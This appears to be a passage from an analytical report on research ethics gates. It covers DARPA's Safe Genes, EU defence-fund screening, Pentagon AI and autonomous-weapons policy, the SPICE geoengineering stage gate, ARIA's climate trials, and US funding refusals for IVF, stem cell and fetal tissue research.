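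The most instructive programme is Safe Genes, which started in 2017. It funded research into ways to control, counter and reverse the effects of genome editing, including gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. Researchers might use one to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria, but a badly designed drive could cross borders and would be difficult to recall.

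Safe Genes included a component for legal, ethical, environmental and dual-use questions, known as LEEDR. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) describes the role of experts on these questions as "counsel". They helped programme managers and research teams find and reduce problems. These advisers can persuade or embarrass a team, but the programme manager controls the money and makes the decisions.

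DARPA's written summary lists publications from the programme but doesn't name an experiment that the advisers changed. The publications give some idea of what the ethics work produced: a standard introduction to gene drives for the public, a study of ways to involve local communities in work on disease-carrying insects, and codes of conduct for gene-drive researchers. The codes could affect later field trials, including ones DARPA doesn't fund, if researchers follow them, but they aren't evidence that a Safe Genes team built a different gene drive.

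DARPA made the biggest safety decision in Safe Genes before the ethics and legal advice, when it chose to fund ways of limiting and undoing genetic changes. Teams that wanted the money had to work on safeguards, so the programme's description changed which technology people tried to build. A funder can shape research this way only when it already knows which danger it wants to reduce.

DARPA describes two other programmes in the same summary. Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy worked on distinguishing hostile people from bystanders in cities, where a mistake could kill a bystander. In the Moment tries to measure how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of a person trusted to make difficult choices. In both, the ethical question is very close to the engineering question. An adviser who explains what makes someone a lawful target is also helping to specify what the software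 has to detect, so advice is probably more likely to change the design here than in a programme on jet engines. DARPA doesn't report any specific changes for these programmes either.

Independent evidence is scarce, and most of it concerns ELSI work in general. Some bioethicists complain that scientists and engineers usually lead these projects and bring in ethicists after the plans are made. The ethicists then become "embedded" in a team whose direction they did not help choose, and they may hesitate to criticise the research that pays their salaries. These critics would prefer ethicists to start work while the technology is still a concept, and sometimes to lead the project.

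Ethics advice early in a project could help, but early advisers have less to go on. The National Academies point out that proposals for basic military research usually don't mention a specific application. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024), Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, gave the example of ARPANET, the agency's forerunner of the internet. The people who worked on it foresaw a good deal, including online games, but not social media. She wanted work on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) to give policymakers enough information to avoid crude choices such as an outright ban. This is a reasonable aim, but an ELSI team could achieve it without changing any of DARPA's designs.

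Programme managers' incentives are another problem. *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023), a comment to DARPA from the Institute for Progress, warned that managers who forecast the risks of their own projects may face pressure to play them down. It proposed that DARPA consult widely about possible harms while a programme was still a proposal, and then estimate their probabilities, such as the chance that an adversary would copy or steal the technology within a given time. It suggested that an in-house team could make these forecasts instead of the managers. It also recommended that the forecasters make many short-term predictions, so that DARPA could check their accuracy.

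The clearest case of an ethical objection ending a DARPA project is the Policy Analysis Market, which the agency was developing in the early 2000s to let people trade on predictions about political events. Critics said that it could give someone a financial reason to commit a terrorist attack, and the project was cancelled in 2003 amid the outcry, with no reviewer involved. The National Academies thought the method arguably promising and regretted that researchers had not explored it more thoroughly. Private prediction markets now take bets on wars and elections, so the cancellation seems to have kept DARPA out of the field but not stopped others from building the technology.

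The Academies nevertheless recommended keeping ethics review at research agencies "as lightweight as possible". They feared that managers would turn a heavier process into a checklist, and they wanted ethics to become part of the agency's culture, with public support from senior leaders and someone accountable for it. This approach is weak because it relies on leaders who care. An unsympathetic director could probably undo such a culture faster than they could remove a formal gate.

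### Screening by the European Defence Fund

The European Defence Fund began in 2021 with about €8 billion for seven years of joint military research and development. The regulation that created it contains two separate barriers.

One check is an ethics screening of each proposal before the European Commission signs a funding agreement. It works much like the EU's civilian review, except that the experts need to know about defence ethics.

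The other is an eligibility rule. The fund may not pay for products that international law prohibits, or for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over the choice of targets and the decision to attack when they strike people. Early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures remain eligible.

The eligibility rule probably affects more designs than the screening does, because applicants can read it before they start. A company that wants the money will write human control into its proposal, and the experts will find nothing to object to. But the rule requires only the "possibility" of meaningful control. A weapon with both a supervised and an unsupervised mode might satisfy it, depending on how strictly the Commission interprets "meaningful". The rule also concerns strikes on people, so it is harder to say whether it covers a weapon that targets vehicles presumed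 empty, since somebody may be inside.

There seems to be no public count of the defence proposals that the screening changed or rejected. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence of which weapons Europe ends up with, because the fund spends a little over €1 billion a year while EU governments spend more than €300 billion on defence. A government that wanted an excluded weapon could pay for it directly, so *d*, the share of changes later undone, could be high even if every company kept its promises to the fund.

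### The Defense Innovation Unit and the Pentagon's AI tenets

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, published responsible AI guidelines in 2021. Its staff and contractors answer questions when they plan, develop and deploy a system. At the planning stage, they have to say what the system is for, how they will measure success, where the data come from, who could be harmed and how they would go back to the old system if the new one failed.

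Some of these questions can affect engineers' work. A team that promises a way to return to the old system has to keep that system working or build a switch. If a team can't find a measure of success, it may realise that it doesn't need AI. But there is no well-documented public case of the unit altering or ending a project because of the guidelines, so we can only guess at their effect.

The evidence on the Pentagon as a whole is slightly better. In 2021 the department issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the results, which came out in October 2026.

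Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. However, four said the requirements for their projects did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use.

The answer about requirements matters most for design because contractors build what the requirements describe and have little reason to add anything else. A principle that appears in a memo but not in the requirements will probably have no effect on the product. Ten projects are too few to show how common this is, and some were at an early stage, so their requirements may still improve.

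The tenets were non-binding guidance, and few people were available to help apply them. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had 10 authorized positions in 2023. In February 2026 only three were filled, and GAO reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials on the projects had told GAO that more access to such experts would help.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

Secrecy would hide a defence review's successes as thoroughly as its failures, so the evidence above does not show that these reviews do nothing. If senior officials had made a company rebuild a missile so that it could not attack after losing contact with its operator, the Pentagon would have a good reason to keep quiet, because the details would show an enemy how the missile behaves. The company would not want to publicise the change either.

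The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Agencies like to publicise advice that makes them look responsible, as DARPA does, so the best examples are probably already public. But agencies are much less free to describe changes to weapons. The lack of public cases is therefore stronger evidence against the influence of DARPA's advisers than against that of senior review.

The Pentagon could publish more without helping an enemy. Each year it could report how many weapons entered senior review, how many passed at the first attempt, how many were sent back and how many received waivers. HHS already publishes a list of its reviews of enhanced pathogens, also a sensitive subject. Inspectors with security clearances could then compare a few original designs with the approved ones.

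The effects of ethics review are hard to separate from those of the law and the military's own interests. The Institute for Progress praises DARPA for the foresight behind the speed and altitude limits on commercial GPS receivers, which make the receivers less useful for guiding missiles. But manufacturers had a more direct reason to build in these limits, because export controls restrict receivers without them. Commanders also don't want a weapon that attacks their own troops, so a military with no ethics review would still demand some kind of off switch. Reviewers deserve credit only for safeguards beyond those that the law or commanders would require anyway.

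### US policy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has weakened several offices that these reviews depend on. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, whose staffs carry out legal reviews of weapons. That May he cut the Pentagon's office for operational testing to about half its size. The legal requirements stayed in place, but the lawyers and officials who approve autonomous weapons need reliable test results and the confidence to object when those results are poor.

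In January 2026 the department announced it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", NPR reports. If he is right that a rival will field AI weapons first, a review that delays an American one by a year harms national security. But his argument applies best to reviews that only cause delay, because a review that catches a weapon likely to fire on its own side would save the military time and lives.

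The department also wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their products, which led to a dispute with one of them, Anthropic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A supplier's own conditions can act as a private gate. Under the new terms, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies would limit use, which makes Directive 3000.09 more important.

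On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive itself and required it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

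Annual updates make sense for a technology that changes this fast, and an update could close the gap for targeting software. But the memorandum's stated aim suggests less review. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's intention to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how a new directive would prevent attacks on American troops and on civilians. He also worried that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident in an allied country, which might then close its bases to US forces.

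Congress has moved slightly in the other direction. One provision, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defense secretary to give notice of waivers. This would at least help settle which explanation for the missing reviews is correct.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a larger change in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators (Coons and Reed, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting a directive. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

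The draft sets unusually specific design requirements. Autonomous weapons would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These requirements could change more weapons than the senior review has, because engineers would have to meet them even for weapons that never reached the reviewers. Investigators could also check a weapon against the records and incident reports after it entered service.

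In its draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so it was not trying to slow them down. The draft would also make the operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

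## Approval in stages: the SPICE geoengineering project and later climate trials

Stage gates let a civilian funder review a project more than once, as the Pentagon does with autonomous weapons. The funder releases money in steps and uses named criteria to make a new decision before each one. OSCIO's *Project Stage-Gating* (2018), an Oregon government guide to managing projects, lists three possible decisions: let the project advance, send it back for rework or stop it.

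A stage gate requires a team to pass a review before it gets the money for its next step, whereas many EU ethics requirements fall due after the team has signed its contract. Britain's public research funders tried a stage gate with a geoengineering project called SPICE, and the experiment they held back never took place.

### The balloon test

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by putting particles into the stratosphere, where they reflect sunlight. SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) studied whether people could do this deliberately. It began in 2010 with a grant of £1.6 million, mainly from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, a guide to geoengineering trials, researchers from four universities wanted to find suitable particles, test a way of delivering them and model their effects.

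SPICE's proposed delivery system was a 20 km hose held up by a giant helium balloon. The researchers planned to try a 1 km version first, to check their computer models against how the balloon and hose moved in the wind. According to Scientific American's *Canceled*, the test would have pumped about 150 litres of water into the air. It would have released no reflective particles and could not have cooled anything.

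EPSRC withheld the money for this test but let the laboratory and modelling work go ahead. Parkhill and Pidgeon, who ran public workshops on the project, report that the proposal's peer reviewers had recommended the stage gate. The physical danger was negligible, and the project had already passed an ordinary ethical review. The funders were worried about what the test might lead to, which IRBs must leave out of their reviews.

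### What the panel decided in June 2011

The panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists. *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (Macnaghten, 2023) gives the panel's five criteria and the results.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks | Passed |
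| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team can explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to outsiders | Passed pending |
| The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and will review them as new information emerges | Passed pending |
| The team has ways to find out what the public and interested groups think of those uses and effects | Passed pending |

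"Passed pending" is a generous label, because the team couldn't receive the money until it had done more work. The two criteria it passed outright are part of most ethics reviews. The other three concerned the technology's future and what other people thought of it.

The workshops supplied half of the evidence for the last criterion. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) describes day-and-a-half workshops in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham with 32 members of the public in total. Almost all were willing to let the test proceed if it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with putting particles into the stratosphere. One participant saw little point in building a delivery system before anyone knew whether the particles would work as intended.

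Thirty-two people in one country can't speak for everyone whom geoengineering might affect, and the funders had chosen the question. The answer also depended on the question. When Macnaghten's seven discussion groups considered geoengineering as a whole in late 2012, participants doubted that any experiment short of full use could reveal its effects, or that democracies could control the technology.

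The panel accepted the workshops as public engagement but told the SPICE team to consult environmental groups and other interested organisations. It also asked for a plan to communicate with people near the test site and a "living document" on the risks, ethics and social effects of the research. None of these requests would have changed the design of the balloon or the hose.

### Why the team cancelled the test

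The team had scheduled the test for October 2011 and briefed the press. Campaign groups then wrote to the minister responsible for climate policy, arguing that SPICE would distract from cutting emissions. The test did not go ahead that autumn, and the team had to pass a second review before running it. In May 2012 the project's partners agreed to cancel the test.

Their explanations differ. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), Matthew Watson, the Bristol scientist who led SPICE, gave three reasons:

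- No international agreement governed this kind of research, and to him even a harmless demonstration felt "somewhat premature", though he added that many of his colleagues disagreed.
- Somebody had applied for a patent on the delivery technology before the project began, and many of the team were unhappy about it.
- Discussing all this properly would take time, and the results were losing their value as the project went on. Any further postponement would in effect be a cancellation.

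Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer working on the balloon, attributed the cancellation to the funder, EPSRC, which had not given the go-ahead. "We've decided we've had enough of waiting," he said. Peter Cox, a climate scientist at Exeter, thought the uncleared stage gate was reason enough to postpone the test. But Pidgeon and colleagues attribute the cancellation mainly to the patent.

Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* names the applicants as consultant Peter Davidson, Hunt, and Hunt's Cambridge colleague Chris Burgoyne. Nobody accused them of wrongdoing. According to *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, a team member's article in The Conversation, the funders knew about the possible conflict of interest before they awarded the grant. But Watson said the project team heard the details only a year into the project. The application was awkward because the partners had signed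 an agreement not to profit from their results, even though Hunt expected no income and said any would go to charity.

These accounts are compatible if the review caused the delay and the delay left time for the patent to affect the project. The test had passed on safety and regulation, so without the stage gate the team would presumably have flown the balloon in October 2011, roughly when the details of the patent came out. The patent helps to explain why the team stopped trying to get through the gate, but not why the balloon still hadn't flown by May 2012.

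Public opposition probably mattered less than the headlines suggested. Watson (2011) wrote on his blog that the decision to postpone came before the campaigners' letter arrived. The opposition may still have had an indirect effect, because some of the team feared that the patent would let critics accuse them of working for money. (Campaigners could also have influenced the funders before they sent any letter, and Watson might not have known.)

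So SPICE counts towards *c*, the rate of design changes, although the panel never refused the test. Much of the change happened because the funder was slow.

### What the cancellation changed

The rest of the project continued much as before. The researchers looked for suitable particles and modelled their effects on the climate, while the engineers worked on computer models of the pump, pipe and balloon. In place of the balloon test they flew kites, using no water, to see how the wind moved the string.

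This was a loss for the engineers, who couldn't fully trust their predictions about the balloon without testing a real one. But John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering, called the test "an optional extra" to research that was scientifically much more important. Watson pointed out that aircraft capable of releasing sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere already existed. The cancellation held up one design for one delivery system, so it probably had little effect on people's ability to cool the planet this way.

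Hunt thought geoengineering was cheap enough that some country would eventually try it, with or without an agreement, and that it was better to do careful research first. That is a good argument for the research in general, but a weaker one for flying the balloon in 2012, since nobody was about to build the 20 km version.

Watson wrote that he was comfortable with having a stage gate because he believed in "collective restraint", but he complained about its timing. In *Nature* in 2011, Macnaghten and the social scientist Richard Owen argued that the funders should have had the framework in place before anyone conceived the project, and that nobody should have announced a test date before the criteria were met. Watson broadly agreed, but said the team had needed clearer signals that a stage gate was coming.

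### Risk registers in nanoscience

EPSRC had already tried a less demanding approach in a funding call that required nanoscience researchers to submit a risk register with their applications. The register was supposed to list any potential environmental, health or societal impacts, along with any ethical concerns. Owen and Goldberg studied the call, and *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) summarises their results.

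Most applicants listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety. Very few discussed effects on the environment, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they had no guidance on how to assess such effects and felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

Like the nanoscience applicants, the SPICE team were mostly engineers and natural scientists, and they might well have filled in a register the same way. But the nanoscience applicants filled in a form only once, before the work began, while a panel read the SPICE team's answers, asked for more, and had to be satisfied before the experiment could start. The SPICE team also had social scientists who had talked to the public.

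This comparison is only suggestive. SPICE was a single project and far more controversial than most nanoscience, so its researchers had more reason to think about society under any procedure. Better instructions, like those Stanford now gives its applicants, might also have helped. Still, applicants can only put on a form what they already know how to think about, whereas a panel with a second decision to make can ask them to learn more before it decides.

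### ARIA's climate cooling programme

Britain is now using staged approval in a much larger programme. In spring 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, announced 22 projects under its £56.8 million Exploring Climate Cooling programme. Watson leads one of them, which flies drones through volcanic plumes. Five of the projects include outdoor experiments, and each must be approved in stages.

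ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* first requires a team to show that its experiment is small, releases nothing toxic, and has effects that are reversible or gone within 24 hours. ARIA then pays for the team to consult local people, who can help design the experiment, and for an independent environmental and legal assessment. If local support is too weak, ARIA puts the experiment on hold.

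ARIA's own staff check the plans next and pass them to an independent committee of specialists in climate science, law, ethics and governance. The committee can recommend approval, ask for revisions or, if the revisions are inadequate, recommend refusal. The chief executive then decides, and must publish the committee's letter with his reply and explain any disagreement. Committee members are free to criticise him in public.

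Several of these rules would have helped SPICE. The teams knew about the process early, and all have signed a pledge to publish their data and license their patents free of charge for research. The technical limits may also have shaped experiments before the committee saw them. One team plans to send milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere on a glider, in a container that releases none of it, and bring it back for analysis.

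### The first decision: Arctic sea ice

The first experiment to reach ARIA's Oversight Committee involves pumping seawater onto Arctic sea ice in winter, where it freezes and thickens the ice. In its letter of 9 December, the committee (ARIA Oversight Committee, 2025) recommended approval on two conditions: ARIA had to confirm that the teams had complied with the law, including Indigenous rights, and the teams had to keep engaging with local communities.

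The committee also wanted ARIA to make its "best effort" to obtain consent from the Inuit Circumpolar Council and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represent Inuit internationally and across Canada. The trial was small, but the committee saw it as a possible first step towards something much bigger, since one partner, Real Ice, says its mission is to "prove and scale" ways of restoring sea ice. It suggested that ARIA could consider postponing the experiment if consent had not come by the start date.

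Ilan Gur, ARIA's chief executive, replied nine days later. He released the money on condition that an independent assessment confirmed legal compliance and that the teams explained to local people how they would handle dissent and withdrawal of consent (ARIA, 2025). Gur was satisfied that Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq, the two communities where the work would take place, had agreed to it. He did not require the consent of the larger Inuit bodies, but he asked his staff to use their "very best efforts" to consult them before the work started and to build consent over time.

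The experiment began in January 2026, and ARIA reported early that year that the assessments for it were complete. The review seems to have changed how the teams dealt with people and kept records, but neither letter includes a request for a different pump, site or area of ice. ARIA describes the trial as the continuation of an earlier one, so some of this work had started before the committee could have stopped it.

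### The other four experiments

In April 2026, Symes (2026), in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, an update by the programme's director, reported that three of the other experiments were still in the first phase of planning and that no UK site had been confirmed. The fourth, on the Great Barrier Reef, had a site already. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* gave these plans as of August:

- **Seawater spray in the UK:** no outdoor work before 2028, and then only with further funding and local support. The first tests would be bursts of spray lasting 5 to 10 minutes.
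- **Electrically charged fog in the UK:** equipment tests in winter 2026 and, if ARIA approves, drones charging a patch of fog the size of a football field in winter 2027.
- **Mineral dust in the stratosphere:** still in early planning, in the UK or abroad.
- **Seawater spray over the Great Barrier Reef:** further trials, which SRM360 lists for 2028 and 2029.

All five experiments were still in the programme, so ARIA had refused none of them outright. One approval is too little evidence to conclude that the process is a formality. The UK spraying trial will be a better test because it needs local support, and no UK community has yet agreed to host such a trial.

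The wider rules are still unfinished. NERC, the environmental research council that helped to pay for SPICE, said in a May report on a public dialogue (NERC, 2026) that it would work with the government, ARIA and its own grant holders to develop a framework for research on reflecting sunlight. Macnaghten and Owen had argued 15 years earlier that the framework should come first.

### What staging adds and what it costs

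With a stage gate, reviewers can use information that didn't exist when the funder chose the project. Nobody could have known in 2010 what the workshop participants would say about SPICE or how campaigners would react. The reviewers' decision can also still affect the project, because the funder can withhold the next payment without having to recover the last one. Stage gates work best when a project has a break before the risky part. SPICE had a natural one, and a developer can create one in an AI training run by pausing to test the model.

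The main drawback of staged approval is delay, which affects harmless experiments as well as dangerous ones. SPICE's engineers waited 11 months after the first review to pump two bathfuls of water into the air. Because their grant had a fixed end, the delay had the effect of a refusal, but nobody had to give reasons for it or defend it. A funder could avoid some of this by committing to a decision date or by extending the grant for as long as its review takes.

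Each step may also look like a small addition to the one before, a problem that faster decisions would not solve. The Arctic trial starts with 0.1 square kilometres of ice and may grow to 1 square kilometre if the communities are supportive. Reviewers could approve a long series of such steps without anyone deciding whether thickening the Arctic's ice is a good idea. SPICE's panel tried to deal with this by asking about future uses before the first flight, and ARIA's committee tried to do so by asking for the consent of Inuit well beyond the two communities next to the ice.

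## What happens to a technology when public funding is refused

After Britain's research council withheld the money for the SPICE balloon, nobody else paid to fly it. In three US cases, the refused work had more supporters. The federal government withheld money from research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), human embryonic stem cells and fetal tissue, but left it legal for anyone who could pay. These cases are therefore good tests of how often refused work goes ahead anyway (displacement).

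### IVF and the board that approved nothing

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb. According to the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, federal rules required an Ethics Advisory Board to review and approve every application for federal IVF research funding. New grants stopped in August 1975. *Past Commissions*, a list of former US bioethics bodies, lists the board as beginning only in 1978, so no application could have been approved for about three years.

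Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England in 1978. Her doctors had worked without support from Britain's Medical Research Council, which turned them down in 1971. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported that experiments in the United States had "virtually ceased" without federal money. Its claim that Brown could not have been born there went too far, because the U.S. ban covered only federal grants.

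The Ethics Advisory Board published its conclusions in May 1979 in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (HEW was the health department of the time). The board thought the embryo deserved "profound respect" but not necessarily the full rights of a person, and it accepted IVF research as a proper use of federal funds. It shut down in 1980 without having approved any applications. The rule requiring its approval stayed in force, so the department could not fund any IVF research.

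The review requirement was meant for judging projects one at a time, but without a board to do the reviews it became a ban, even though its only reviewers had approved of the research in principle. The lack of a board kept federal money out of a whole field for more than a decade, a much broader effect than that of SPICE's delay, which ended one small test.

Private clinics developed IVF anyway. The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981, after treatment at a clinic in Norfolk, Virginia, that had no federal research money. This was about three and a half years after Louise Brown's birth in England, but the funding rule doesn't explain the whole delay, since most other countries were behind England too. The refusal had little lasting effect on which technologies exist.

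The refusal of public funding probably had more effect on what doctors knew about IVF. Few couples paying for a chance of a baby will also pay for a study of why embryos fail to implant or how IVF children are doing at age ten. Clinics could learn by treating patients, but they had less reason than a public funder to pay for such research. In 1992 Congress passed a law requiring clinics to report their success rates, which suggests that patients had not been getting reliable figures. Ten years earlier, a federal funder could have demanded such data from the teams it paid.

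Privately funded research also gets less scientific scrutiny. The Institute of Medicine, which organised a study of fetal research in the early 1990s, observed that private funders often lack the formal peer review that government agencies use.

The gate may have made IVF less safe, but there is no good estimate of the harm, and American doctors could read IVF research from countries that funded it.

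The NIH Revitalization Act, which became law on 10 June 1993, ended the requirement for board approval. Opponents of embryo research felt that the change had gone unnoticed. *The Case of the Missing Moratorium*, published by the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, complains that nobody asked about the IVF moratorium before the House voted.

Federal money for IVF research still did not follow. The ban had so far been accidental, but Congress made it deliberate in 1995 by passing the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which prohibited federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012, *Growing Stem Cells*). IVF usually creates more embryos than a patient needs, so the amendment ruled out most research on it.

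### The 2001 limits on stem cell research

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so scientists hoped to use them to study early development and repair damaged tissue. In 1998, James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues were the first to isolate them from human embryos. The work involved destroying embryos, which made it ineligible for federal funding, so the discovery that started the field was displaced to private money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

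In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed researchers to use federal money to study existing stem cell lines (populations of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory), but not to create new lines or study lines created later. These limits did not apply to money from private donors, companies or states.

This was a compromise, and the first clear route to federal money for such research. But most of the older lines had been in contact with mouse cells, which made them a poor basis for treatments. Scientists with federal grants who also wanted to use newer lines needed two laboratories, kept physically and organisationally apart. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, told The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work in the field because it was time-consuming and took resources from other things.

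### How Furman, Murray and Stern measured the effect

Furman and colleagues needed to estimate how much Americans would have published on stem cells without the limits. Comparing the number of American papers before and after 2001 would show little about the limits' effect, because the field was new and growing everywhere.

They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, from a list NIH published in June 2001, and counted the later papers that cited them. A scientist building on this work would almost have to cite at least one of the 16, so the citations show roughly who was continuing it and where.

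The comparison group was 51 important papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Researchers in the United States had made the key discovery in both fields in 1998, and scientists in 2001 thought the two fields about equally important. Before the limits, American authors wrote a similar share of the papers citing each group. Nobody restricted money for RNA interference, and the techniques were too different for laboratories to switch easily between the fields.

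The method is called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, American citations of the stem cell papers rise from 100 to 120 a year, a factor of 1.2, while foreign citations rise from 100 to 300, a factor of 3. The ratio of American to foreign growth is 0.4. Some of that gap may reflect a general decline in American science relative to other countries, so the method makes the same comparison for the RNA papers. If American citations of those papers grow by a factor of 1.6 and foreign ones by a factor of 2, the ratio is 0.8. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives 0.5, so American stem cell research is at half the level we would expect. The real model also adjusts for each paper's age, the calendar year and the fact that some papers attract more citations than others.

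| Years | US stem cell output against the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | about 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | about 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | about 29% lower |

Relative to the expected level, American output was lowest in 2003, at about 40%. By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Who recovered, and with whose money

The 25 leading US research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Over the whole period, output fell short by about 33% at the leading universities and 46% at the others.

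Furman and colleagues think the leading universities found other funding. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists did their embryonic work in separate laboratories. Most universities couldn't raise that much, so although the rule applied equally to everyone, it did the most damage to those that relied on federal grants.

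State funding came too late to start the recovery in American output, which began in 2004. New Jersey, the first state to pay out research grants, did so in December 2005.

Foreign partners mattered from the beginning. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number with only American authors fell further than the number of joint or wholly foreign papers. Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden had permissive rules, so an American scientist could leave the work on new cell lines to a partner there and do the rest at home.

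This suggests that *d*, the share of changes later undone, depends on when researchers measure it. Researchers who stopped in 2003 would have concluded that the limits worked, while those who looked only at 2007 might have found no effect.

Some of the recovery may not have been displacement, though. Government spending on human embryonic stem cell research rose from about $24 million in 2005 to $88 million in 2008, all of it on approved lines. The study doesn't sort papers by funder or cell line, so its later counts presumably include some papers from this permitted work.

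### How far to trust the estimate

This is one of the few causal estimates of what happens when a government restricts research money. Unusually lucky circumstances made it possible. The limits affected one narrow field, had a clear date, and did not apply to a similar field, and their terms surprised both scientists and journalists.

Ethics reviews rarely provide a clean test of how refusing public funding affects a technology. Reviewers refuse projects because something about them looks worse, so refused and approved projects differ from the start. If the refused projects later do badly, the refusal may not be the reason. There are also very few refusals to study.

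American output was already falling in 2001, although most papers published that year must have been started before the funding limits of August. NIH had invited applications in 2000, but the new administration stopped considering them while it reviewed the policy. Furman and colleagues accept that uncertainty, rather than the limits themselves, may have discouraged some of the work.

The result also depends on the comparison group. It was similar when the comparison was with papers printed next to the stem cell papers in the same journals. But when human embryonic work was compared with research on adult and animal stem cells, American output fell behind only in 2002 and 2003. The researchers had expected a weaker result there, because scientists who gave up on human embryos could move into those neighbouring fields, so the policy would affect them too. Such moves are also a change in what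 researchers work on, but the main estimate doesn't count them as a success or a failure.

The study's main limitation as evidence about ethics gates is that Bush's decision was political. No committee read a proposal and asked for a safer design. The study can show how researchers respond to losing funding, but not whether an ethics review would have refused the right projects.

Displacement may work differently for a single project. When a whole field lost federal support, famous universities had a cause to raise money for, and patients' groups and state governments joined in. A lone researcher whose proposal fails an ethics review lacks that support, but may need only one sympathetic donor. I would guess that most refused single projects stop, as four of the deferred proposals at Chlebowski's hospital did, but nobody has followed enough of them to know.

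### The fetal tissue board of 2020

The federal government has changed its policy on funding fetal tissue research several times. Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026) lists a 1988 moratorium on federal funding for research with tissue from induced abortions, its removal in 1993, and new restrictions in 2019. The 2019 rules barred government scientists from doing such research and required an ethics board to review outside proposals that NIH might fund.

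NIH's *Report of the Human Fetal Tissue Research Ethics Advisory Board* (2020) records the board's votes on 14 proposals at its only meeting, on 31 July 2020. The board advised the health secretary to withhold funding from 13 of them. Two of these votes were unanimous, and one was 8 to 7.

The members could vote only on whether to withhold money, and could not ask for changes. Many of their objections were to problems that applicants could have fixed. Some proposals didn't state how much tissue the team would use. Some consent forms didn't promise that donating tissue would leave the method of abortion unchanged, and one proposal included three forms in foreign languages without a translation. An ordinary review board would probably have sent such proposals back for correction. In at least two cases, a review board had already approved the forms.

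Several members also objected to the research design, because they thought researchers could use tissue from miscarriages or models grown from other cells. Other members answered that miscarried tissue often has genetic abnormalities and usually reaches the laboratory in worse condition. Some members liked particular projects apart from their use of fetal tissue, but they could not vote separately for the rest of a project.

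The proposal that passed, by 9 votes to 6, would use only tissue already in storage. It aimed to improve a model so that later researchers wouldn't need fetal tissue.

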